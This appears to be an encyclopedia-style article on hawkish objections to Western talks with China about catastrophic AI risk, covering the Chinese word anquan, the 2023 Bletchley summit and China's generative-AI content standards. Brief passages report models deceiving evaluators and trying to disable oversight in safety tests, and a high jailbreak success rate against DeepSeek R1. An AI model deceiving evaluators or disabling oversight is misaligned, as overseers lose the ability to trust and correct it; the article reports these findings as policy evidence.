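# Hawkish objections to engaging China on catastrophic AI risk

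## The objection, its parts, and the Chinese word for safety

Since 2023, Western governments and researchers have held talks with China, on and off, about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass harm. National-security conservatives and some analysts outside the right object to these talks. They say that Chinese officials use "AI safety" to mean the security of the Communist Party, that talking to them makes this aim look respectable, and that China uses the talks to gain technology or time. Supporters reply that an AI system beyond anyone's control would hurt both sides, whatever their politics.

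The dispute has sharpened as the talks have become more official. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the agreement in a bulletin of a few sentences, *Urgent* (2026).

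The objectors are often called China hawks, meaning people who would rather confront or contain the Chinese government than accommodate it. The name fits loosely, because some hawks are Democrats and some want talks. When Semafor collected senators' views after Donald Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, backed a dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft likely.

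People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI model, for example to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. They could also lose control of an AI system, so that nobody could direct, correct or stop it. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, thinks both dangers are no longer theoretical. On misuse, his column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, points to Mythos, a model that can find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. The American company Anthropic released it that April, only on a limited basis. On loss of control, Beall cites American labs' own safety evaluations, in which models have tried to deceive their evaluators or disable oversight. Those were controlled tests, though Beall says similar behaviour has started to appear in working systems.

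Diplomats divide the talks into Track 1, between governments, and Track 2, in which scholars, scientists or former officials meet without authority to make commitments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, it helped prepare for a Track 1 meeting in Geneva in May 2024. By September 2026, there was an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities, as Ruwitch (2026) describes in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

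Some critics object to unofficial contact as much as to official contact. In April 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, put two Chinese AI experts on a Capitol Hill panel about existential risk. Michael Rosen, a fellow at the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, was appalled. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), he likened asking such people how to develop technology responsibly to having foxes guard a henhouse.

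### One word where English has two

English speakers tend to say "safety" when they worry about accidents and faults, and "security" when they worry about enemies, as in "aviation safety" and "airport security". Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out, and English speakers don't always keep them apart. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute.

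ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* defines the two readings of *anquan*, as applied to AI, roughly as follows. AI safety means making sure that systems behave as intended and cause no unintended harm, while AI security means protecting those systems from outside threats or misuse. The hawks have a third reading in mind, the security of a government against what an AI system might tell its citizens. Chinese political doctrine is more helpful than the dictionary for understanding that reading.

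Xi set out the doctrine in April 2014, at the first meeting of China's National Security Commission. Western writers often call it "comprehensive national security", though the official translation uses "holistic" instead of "comprehensive". Xi listed eleven kinds of security, from political and military to ecological and nuclear, and the Chinese term for each uses the word *anquan*. "Political security" is the official term for protecting Communist Party rule and the political system; Western writers often call this "regime security".

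People often summarise the doctrine as having political security as its foundation. The Chinese wording supports this summary, since Xi called political security the *genben* (根本), or root. The official English differs slightly. In Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the people's security is the "ultimate goal", political security is the "fundamental task", and economic security is the "foundation". A bilingual text from Henan University, also titled *A Holistic View of National Security*, describes political security as "of overarching importance". Xi was open about the purpose when he told the commission that the Party should make national security its top priority in order to secure its own leading role.

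The hawks have reason to be suspicious, because a Chinese official who talks about the *anquan* of AI is using a word that Xi Jinping has connected with the Party's survival. But Xi has also connected it with ecology and nuclear materials, so readers can't tell from the doctrine what the word means in any particular sentence about AI.

For years, Party leaders said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The slash comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and uses it in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) wherever *anquan* could mean either. A Western engineer would probably take the phrase to describe a model that does what its operators want, but Sheehan thought the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. "Controllable" is ambiguous too, since it can refer to political control,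 cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*.

Sometimes the surrounding text favours reading *anquan* as "safety". In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system of AI *anquan* oversight. The official English translation uses "safety", but "AI security supervision" would also be a correct translation, and would make many Western readers think of censorship. Sheehan noted that the clause came in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with content produced by generative AI. He concluded that the clause was about large-scale threats to the public.

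A Chinese document translated with the word "safety" can still have a lot of political content, as a 2025 national standard shows. Its Chinese authors used the words "basic security requirements" in its English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed "security" to "safety" because, according to a note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse. Yet the standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", as Alex Colville observes in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

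### Four claims

The objection to talks usually arrives as a single complaint. It contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Meaning: when Chinese officials say AI safety, they mean the security of the Party.
- Legitimacy: talks lend that aim standing.
- Exploitation: China uses talks for gain, whether in technology, in time or in relief from export controls (here, US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them).
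- Compliance: China will not keep the agreements it makes.

Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk, both of the American Enterprise Institute, make the meaning claim bluntly in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026). They write that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They also make a version of the legitimacy claim, that Beijing earns diplomatic credit from its AI initiatives even where its engagement is mostly performance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different version after the Sanders panel. The Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

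Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, focus mainly on exploitation and compliance. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) they predict that Beijing will trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the centre of its nuclear programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities with ties to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. On compliance, they accuse China of flouting UN sanctions on North Korea that it had voted for.

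One version of the exploitation claim doesn't assume bad faith. Many techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method works just as well if the raters reward loyalty to the Party. Chinese labs already use it, so the question is about techniques they don't yet have. The United States can also gain from talks. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) cites former American officials who said that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

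Whether the meaning claim is true does not settle the other claims. Suppose it is right and the Party cares only about its own survival. The Party would still have a strong reason to keep a model that can design pathogens away from terrorists, and it might honour a narrow agreement to do so out of self-interest. If the claim is wrong and Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as any researcher in San Francisco, they could still ask for chips, and they could still break an agreement to slow down if they suspected the Americans of cheating or saw a chance to catch up.

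Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, holds something close to that second combination. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of certain dangerous models. But he expects China to break any agreement that limits its progress, because its leaders worry more about falling behind. He also thinks nobody could verify such an agreement.

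The concern about legitimacy is harder to separate from the rest of the objection. If Chinese officials mean the same thing by safety as Western scientists do, it's hard to see the harm in giving that aim some legitimacy. Bessent's version avoids this problem because he objects to anyone but the United States setting the standard, but that is no longer an argument about the Party's idea of safety.

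The claims don't all lead to the same policy, either. Colville makes the meaning claim at length and still says scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risk. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take a larger part in international AI governance, because staying out leaves it to Beijing. McGuire would accept a dialogue limited to safety, provided Washington tightens export controls at the same time. Of these writers, only de la Bruyère and Picarsic dismiss cooperation on AI outright, calling it "a fool's errand". They never argue from what the Chinese mean by "safety", so rebutting the meaning claim doesn't answer them.

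The case for talking starts from the fact that a dangerous model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts it. Beall adds in a Townhall column that a mutual threat gives both governments a reason to coordinate even when neither trusts the other. Sheehan notes that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, though he concedes that AI safety has no equivalent yet.

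This reply answers the meaning claim well, because it doesn't depend on the two sides agreeing about values. It answers the compliance claim less well, since a government can fear a danger and still cheat. How much cheating matters depends on the purpose of the talks, because if the two sides only exchange information, they make few promises that either could break. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation.

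### What would count as legitimation

Legitimacy is the vaguest of the four claims, and it needs pinning down before anyone can check it. Three different things might count.

One part of the objection is that taking part in talks gives a government status. This was at issue as early as 2023, when Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, wrote a letter opposing China's invitation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Chinese officials do seem to value being included. According to Sheehan, they have said repeatedly that they fear exclusion from international governance. But every meeting confers some status on everyone present, so by this measure even useful talks fail. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, who took part in preparatory discussions in Shanghai and Beijing, denies that making common cause on shared risks is a concession.

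Political-security language in a joint text would be a more serious kind of legitimation. China's 2025 AI safety framework names threats to "ideological safety" as a risk. If a declaration signed by the United States or Britain included that phrase, the hawks would have strong evidence for their objection.

The last is the spread of Chinese rules through international bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations in 2025, many on AI and the internet. But a proposal isn't yet a standard. Wong and Fedasiuk worry most about the export of data centres and networks with Chinese rules attached, which can go ahead whether or not Washington talks to Beijing about catastrophic risk. The spread of Chinese rules is a reason to avoid talks only where the talks contributed to it.

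Each case from Bletchley onwards should therefore be judged by whose concept of safety appears in what the parties agreed. Language about keeping AI under human control, or keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, matches what Western scientists mean by safety, while language about protecting ideology or a political system from AI matches what the Party means by political security. Some phrases will be hard to place, such as "respect for sovereignty", which Chinese diplomats favour but which is also standard in United Nations texts. Comparing the versions helps where a text exists in both languages, because "safety" in the English will probably be *anquan* in the Chinese, and each government can choose the reading it prefers.

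The test can't show whether China got chips from the talks or kept its word. That takes evidence of what each side asked for and what it did afterwards. The test also needs a text with specific content, and the Xinhua bulletin of September 2026 mentions "AI-related risks and benefits" without naming any risks.

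## The invitation to the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the AI Safety Summit because governments didn't yet agree on the dangers of advanced AI. He explained this in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. He warned that terrorists might use AI to help make biological weapons, that criminals might use it for fraud and cyberattacks, and that in the most extreme case humanity might lose control of it completely. He wanted the countries attending to agree on the first international statement about these risks.

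After the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare it as Sunak's representative, told MPs what the word "safety" in its name covered. His evidence is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said safety meant knowing what powerful AI systems could do, limiting who could use them, and getting them to act as their users intended. His wide definition also included the risks of bias, election interference and misinformation, but it didn't cover protecting a government from its critics.

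At first China seemed unlikely to be invited. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, reported in June that Downing Street would speak only of "like-minded" countries. Two Conservatives who chaired Commons committees wanted China there. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and thought strict international rules needed everyone's agreement from the start. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, also hoped for global standards, but her first reason was that Britain needed to understand China's AI capabilities better.

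On 10 September the press reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The Speaker told the Commons the next day that police had made two arrests in March (Hansard, 2023). The researcher insisted that he was completely innocent.

Conservative backbenchers used that day's debate to press Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, to call China a threat. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wanted the government to designate China the largest threat to freedom and democracy. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader whom China had sanctioned in 2021, asked why ministers wouldn't call China a threat if they believed it was one. Dowden called China the "No. 1 state-based threat" to Britain's economic security, but said that cutting off contact altogether was unrealistic. Much of the later row over the summit continued this argument, which had little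 to do with AI.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation eight days later. He said Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, describes reporters asking whether China now counted as like-minded. Sunak's spokesman replied that China was an authoritarian country and that Britain would engage with it only when doing so served the British public. On the same day, an MP asked the science department in writing how the invitation might affect national security. The department's answer four weeks later, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeated Cleverly's sentence almost word for word and did not describe any assessment of the effect on national security.

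Beijing seems to have wanted to attend. The day before Cleverly's announcement, the state newspaper China Daily ran an editorial headlined *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). But China left open the possibility of withdrawing, particularly after the United States tightened its export controls in mid-October, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Dowden confirmed only on 26 October that China had accepted.

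### Truss's letter

Truss wrote to Sunak the same day, asking him to withdraw the invitation, and published the letter on X. City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes most of it. Different sentences in the short letter support quite different claims.

Truss began by saying she was "deeply disturbed" that the government meant to welcome representatives of a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She objected to the welcome itself, so this is the legitimacy claim. Chatham House quotes her making a related point, that Britain should work with allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Supporters of the invitation didn't dispute the oppression. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security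 Centre, thought Sunak was right to invite China but called concern about its misuse of surveillance technology "entirely legitimate". Truss's complaint would apply equally to a summit on shipping or vaccines, and it doesn't explain why a meeting about AI-assisted bioweapons would make Chinese surveillance more respectable.

Truss also said that Beijing thinks about AI differently from the West, regarding it as "a means of state control" and a tool for national security. This is close to the meaning claim, but she was describing what China wants to use AI for, while the meaning claim concerns what Chinese officials want AI to be safe from. The two are connected, because a government that uses AI to control its citizens will probably regard an unruly chatbot as a danger. But the same government could also fear losing control of AI, perhaps more so if its police depended on it. China is also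 not alone in wanting to use AI for national security. In June, Lord Sedwill, a former British national security adviser, had called AI "the future of defence capability".

Pia Hüsch, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, had put the claim about differing meanings better two days earlier. In evidence published in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023), she told MPs that China had written rules for generative AI and deepfakes to secure social order and "its own regime stability". Its definition of a risk, she said, was certainly not Britain's. But she drew the opposite conclusion to Truss and thought dialogue on regulation was "pivotal". She proposed adding detail to vague principles so that everyone could see where the two sides disagreed.

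Truss then turned to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2020 Dowden, as digital secretary, had decided to remove its equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes the passage in full. Truss wrote that "these and other concerns" had been a significant factor in his decision, and that it "should have informed" the summit's guest list. This is the closest she came to the exploitation claim, because the worry about Huawei was that a company close to the Chinese government would have its equipment inside British infrastructure. The ban is a weak precedent because guests at a two-day conference don't install equipment. The House of Lords Library notes that the Huawei phase-out was to last until the end of 2027, which suggests how deeply the company's equipment was built in. The comparison would work if Britain had planned to let Chinese officials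 examine Western AI models, but it had no such plan. Dowden saw no contradiction, and had cited the Huawei ban in September as evidence that the government could engage with China without being naive.

Truss's last argument was that no reasonable person "expects China to abide by anything agreed at this kind of ...", given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Dowden had already given MPs some possible grounds for that view when he cited China's conduct in Hong Kong and the South China Sea. Unlike the rest of the letter, Truss's claim is a prediction, so events could in principle prove it wrong. It is also an odd reason for withdrawing an invitation. If China breaks its agreements, Britain should avoid any agreement that depends on China's word, but it could still listen to Chinese officials.

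### Duncan Smith and Seely

Duncan Smith opposed inviting China even before Cleverly confirmed the invitation. He told the Daily Mail, in remarks that HuffPost UK reported, that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak". By late October he was calling the invitation "astonishing" and saying the government's stance "smells of appeasement" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*).

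His remark about weakness is an unusual version of the legitimacy claim because he worried more about Britain's standing than China's. Chatham House took the opposite view. Several leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, were going to miss the summit, so a Chinese delegation would help Britain look capable of leading on AI. Hawks could use this argument too, because Britain would be in a poor position to bargain if it badly needed China to attend.

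Appeasement means giving an aggressive state something it wants in the hope that it will behave better, so the charge holds only if China received a concession. The seat at the summit was a concession if Beijing valued it, but it's hard to find another. Britain had not reversed its decision on Huawei, and Washington had just made it harder for China to buy chips.

Other hawkish Conservative MPs, unnamed in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, accused the government of "failing to think long term" about China. That accusation is too general to be evidence for any of the four claims.

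Bob Seely, a Conservative on the Foreign Affairs Committee who had also pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, told the Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news". He agreed with much of what the other hawks said. He thought China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", a mild form of the exploitation claim. In his worst case, which was close to Truss's fear of state control, rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened and make opposition impossible. But he didn't want to shut China out before the conversation had started, and he thought there was always some hope that China would change. He also expected open and closed societies to compete for "countries in the middle", including India and states in the Middle East and South America.

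Two days earlier, at the hearing where Hüsch spoke, Seely had asked about working closely with like-minded countries while seeking only general principles with China and Russia. The summit largely worked that way. Seely and Truss had similar fears but gave Sunak opposite advice, so the hawks' view of China did little to settle whether to invite it.

### The government's answer

Sunak defended the invitation without challenging Truss's description of China. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China had been right even if it wasn't easy. This argument depends only on the countries sharing a danger, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, gave the Foreign Affairs Committee an example. He said China had no more wish than Britain to see everybody gain the ability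 to make weapons of mass destruction.

Dowden was more guarded. Ministers expected the Chinese to come, he said, but "you wait and see who actually turns up at these events".

Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), the minister for AI, gave the fullest reply to the hawks. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, he said the summit would deal with "the safety of our species" and that Britain would not discuss advances in AI, which it wouldn't want to share "with anybody but our allies". This is a reasonable answer to the exploitation claim, but safety and technology are harder to separate than Berry suggested, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable, as RAND's researchers later pointed out.

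Berry also said that the world could not have one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everyone else. Clifford contradicted him within days of the summit, telling MPs that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as Western countries because the two sides did not cooperate on security, though he hoped their standards might converge. If separate regimes are as dangerous as Berry thought, the summit did not remove the danger.

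None of these ministers addressed Truss's prediction that China would break its word. Martin came closest when he argued that no set of global rules would be "worthy of the name" without Beijing's signature, but Truss's point was that the signature would be worthless. Martin's other argument, that keeping China out of the discussion would do nothing to slow its development of AI, is stronger because it doesn't rely on Chinese good faith.

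### Two meetings on the second day

Forrest and Devlin reported before the summit that, under the government's compromise, Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on Wednesday 1 November. On Thursday he appeared in none of the official handshakes and was missing from the group photograph.

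On Friday his ministry said that he had nevertheless attended a ministerial meeting at Bletchley Park on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) was the first report of his attendance. The ministry told reporters to ask the British about the arrangements. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries, and Sunak had already avoided a direct answer when a journalist asked why China was missing.

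Clifford told MPs the following week that Thursday had two tracks. Sunak chaired a session on security cooperation for like-minded countries only, while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, chaired another to which ministers from all 28 countries were invited. Wu was in Donelan's session. Its main result was an agreement to commission a report on the state of AI science, to be chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

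In Sunak's session, governments and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Reuters reported speculation that China's absence from the public events meant it had refused to back the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never meant to include China in what he called "quite intrusive safety testing". He said Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee who thought inviting China had been sensible, said this could change.

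The list of participants supports Clifford. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It leaves out eighteen of the countries at the summit, including Ireland, Spain and Switzerland. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, the kind of countries that Seely expected the open and closed societies to fight over, are also among the eighteen.

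This explains why Wu wasn't in the room with Sunak, but not why the British kept quiet about the other room. Dowden told Bloomberg TV that China's presence might not be "appropriate" in some sessions. Reuters also mentioned protocol, since Wu was junior to the other participants. Perhaps ministers didn't want a photograph that Truss and Duncan Smith could use. If so, they had accepted part of the legitimacy claim, because they let China take part in the second day's work but withheld the visible status that went with it. Beijing broke the silence after one day.

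### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, China and the other countries agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers both kinds of catastrophe that worried Sunak. They agreed that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

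The Declaration's wording on control is milder than Sunak's. He had spoken of humanity losing control of AI completely, but the phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear in the Declaration. (Some Chinese scientists at the summit signed a stronger warning, but they weren't speaking for their government.) Still, a system that stops following human intentions is what Western researchers mean by a control problem, and it has nothing to do with what a chatbot might say about the Communist Party.

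The Bletchley Declaration contains no political-security language. The countries didn't mention ideology, social stability or sovereignty, and in the English version the word "security" occurs only in "food security" and "cybersecurity". They did affirm that governments need to address the questions AI raises about human rights, privacy and transparency. A hawk could fairly answer that China's agreement doesn't mean much if it will agree to a sentence about protecting human rights. But that objection is about compliance, and the Declaration is still evidence against the hawks on whose concept of safety the parties adopted.

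Two passages leave some room for another reading. In the first, the countries accepted that each might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could rely on those words to keep treating forbidden political content as a safety risk at home, but it could have done so without them. The clause was just as useful to Britain, which was in no hurry to pass an AI law, while the European Union was finishing one. The second passage concerns disinformation, a word that an authoritarian government can apply to its critics. But the British had their own reasons for including it, since Berry had said that his biggest immediate worry was the effect of deepfakes on democracy.

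The Chinese delegation asked for more than it got. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, and urged countries to attach "equal importance to development and security". It also offered to work with others on the Global Security Initiative, Xi's wider programme for international security. The Declaration included none of these. It partly reflects China's request to give developing countries more say, in lines about closing the digital divide and helping poorer countries build AI capacity, but Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria were also at the summit and could have raised the issue without China.

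The Declaration is not binding and contains no inspections, penalties, reporting duties or deadlines. Its verbs are "affirm", "encourage", "welcome" and "resolve". The countries resolve to cooperate on identifying risks and to build their own policies. Clifford said the drafters had to keep it "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China. Martin thought it thin on detail, and felt that calling the event a summit had been a mistake because the word made people expect a legally binding agreement. The Declaration was also the opposite of what Hüsch had recommended, since vague principles allow each government to keep its own idea of what counts as a risk.

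### Which predictions the summit could test

At the end of the summit, Sunak said that some people had told him Britain shouldn't invite China and others that it would never get an agreement with China, and that "both were wrong" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). But whether to invite China was a question of judgement, which China's signing of an agreement doesn't settle.

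A week later, Donelan gave the Commons a longer list of failed predictions, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). People had said that China wouldn't come and wouldn't sign. According to Donelan, they had then said it wouldn't agree to keep collaborating in the long term, "but it did that as well". The first two forecasts were wrong. On the third, Donelan could point only to an agreement to collaborate, since the summit had ended just seven days earlier. Truss had made none of these forecasts; she had expected China to agree to things and then ignore them.

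Her prediction went untested because the Declaration contained almost nothing that China could violate. The nearest things to firm commitments were to nominate experts for Bengio's report and to meet again in 2024. China could do both while giving up little, so even full compliance would be weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on its most advanced models.

The public evidence on exploitation favours the government. China took no part in the session on testing Western models, and it came to Bletchley even though the United States had just tightened its chip controls. Seely's worry that Chinese officials would learn by watching what everyone was doing is harder to check, because such learning would leave little public trace.

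Of the hawks' claims, the one about legitimacy got the fairest test. Wu had a speaking slot at the opening session and a platform for Xi's initiative, so China did gain some status. The hawks never showed that this status advanced the Party's idea of safety, and the Declaration is evidence that it didn't. A year later the Carnegie Endowment judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", because of the need to bring China into the discussion. Neither that judgment nor any wording in a declaration would persuade a critic who objects to any public welcome for the Chinese government.

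The summit also could not settle what Chinese officials mean by AI safety. They accepted a text written largely in Western terms, but they may have done so because they shared its concerns or because they found it harmless. Clifford, who had worked with Chinese officials while preparing the summit, told MPs that China's existing AI rules were much stricter than anything in the West. He thought this was partly for "obvious political reasons", since a state without freedom of speech has to restrict its models more.

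## What Chinese policy documents mean by AI safety

Analysts at the European Values Center, a think tank in Prague, write without qualification that AI safety in China refers to "safeguarding regime security, political stability, and alignment with its core socialist values" rather than to protecting users. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written the opposite, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project quoted Clark's line in July 2025 as an example of a belief that "deserves caution". China publishes most of its AI rules, so anyone can check these claims against them.

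Each side can cite documents that support its view, partly because the documents differ in legal weight. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to softer, voluntary measures. Rules about political content fall mostly near the binding end and warnings about catastrophe mostly near the soft end.

### The content rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, but not to those that only develop it or use it internally. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They must also keep their models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system,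 damages the country's image or undermines social stability. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) gives this kind of content control as an example of an AI issue on which Britain should not work with China, because it conflicts with freedom of expression.

The Measures also forbid discrimination and protect privacy and intellectual property. They contain nothing about weapons or loss of control. Companies need a security assessment if their service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, which suggests that the drafters were worried about AI's influence on the public.

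In February 2024 a technical committee, TC260, worked out how a company should show that its model complies. TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards, and it called this document TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company must assemble a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers 31 risks. Its assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The committee divided the risks into five groups:

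| Group | Risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 20 |

The only political risks are in the first group, which also includes non-political ones. Three of its eight risks concern the state itself: inciting people to subvert state power, endangering national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism or social instability. Most governments would want a chatbot to avoid two others, terrorism and ethnic hatred, though Chinese authorities have applied the word "extremism" to ordinary religious practice in Xinjiang. The remaining three are violence and obscenity, "false and harmful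 information", and anything else the law prohibits. Officials could stretch the last two to cover criticism of the Party.

Three of the 31 risks are political on a narrow count, and eight are on a wide one. The other 23 resemble the concerns of EU consumer law. The European Values Center is wrong to say that the Chinese idea of AI safety leaves users out.

Still, the committee gave politics more weight than the count suggests. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The list only has to cover the first two groups, with at least 200 words for each risk to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those the assessors sample. Another 500 questions deal with subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may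 refuse no more than 5% of the sample from this second set, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot decline every political question and has to teach it to discuss politics acceptably.

The general provisions cover long-term risks in one sentence. In it, the committee told providers to pay close attention to these risks, to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The sentence covers most of what had worried Sunak four months earlier. But none of the 31 risks covers these dangers, so a company could pass without checking whether its model deceives people or helps them make a pathogen.

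Although TC260-003 is not a law, companies based the assessment they submit when registering a model with the regulator on it, and most public chatbots need that registration. GB/T 45654, the national standard that CSET's translators retitled, took over this role in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but companies that want approval have little reason to ignore it.

All this compulsory testing may have crowded out testing for catastrophic risks. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk conversation from May 2026, Sheehan says that Chinese labs test for frontier risks far less than American labs do, and he blames the regulatory burden. Chinese companies have so many compulsory checks that they don't add voluntary ones, he says, while American companies, which have few obligations, have put a lot of effort into voluntary testing.

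*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, cites American government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528. Standard jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. DeepSeek operates under China's content rules, so a company can evidently satisfy the censors and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

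### Loss of control enters the texts

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for years ahead. Its decision called for the system of AI *anquan* oversight that Sheehan took to be about large-scale threats to the public. An expert told China Media Project that this was the first document at so high a level to mention AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content safety. The expert also thought Chinese leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power, and no longer mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That is a real change, but it doesn't show that they worry about AI escaping human control.

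Singer also cites a study guide to the decision. Xi and three senior advisers edited the guide, which tells officials to take AI safety seriously and links it to national security. Singer counts this among the signs that the leadership knows about catastrophic risks. But Xi's doctrine of national security covers so much that the link is ambiguous. The clause's placement next to disasters and biosafety is still better evidence.

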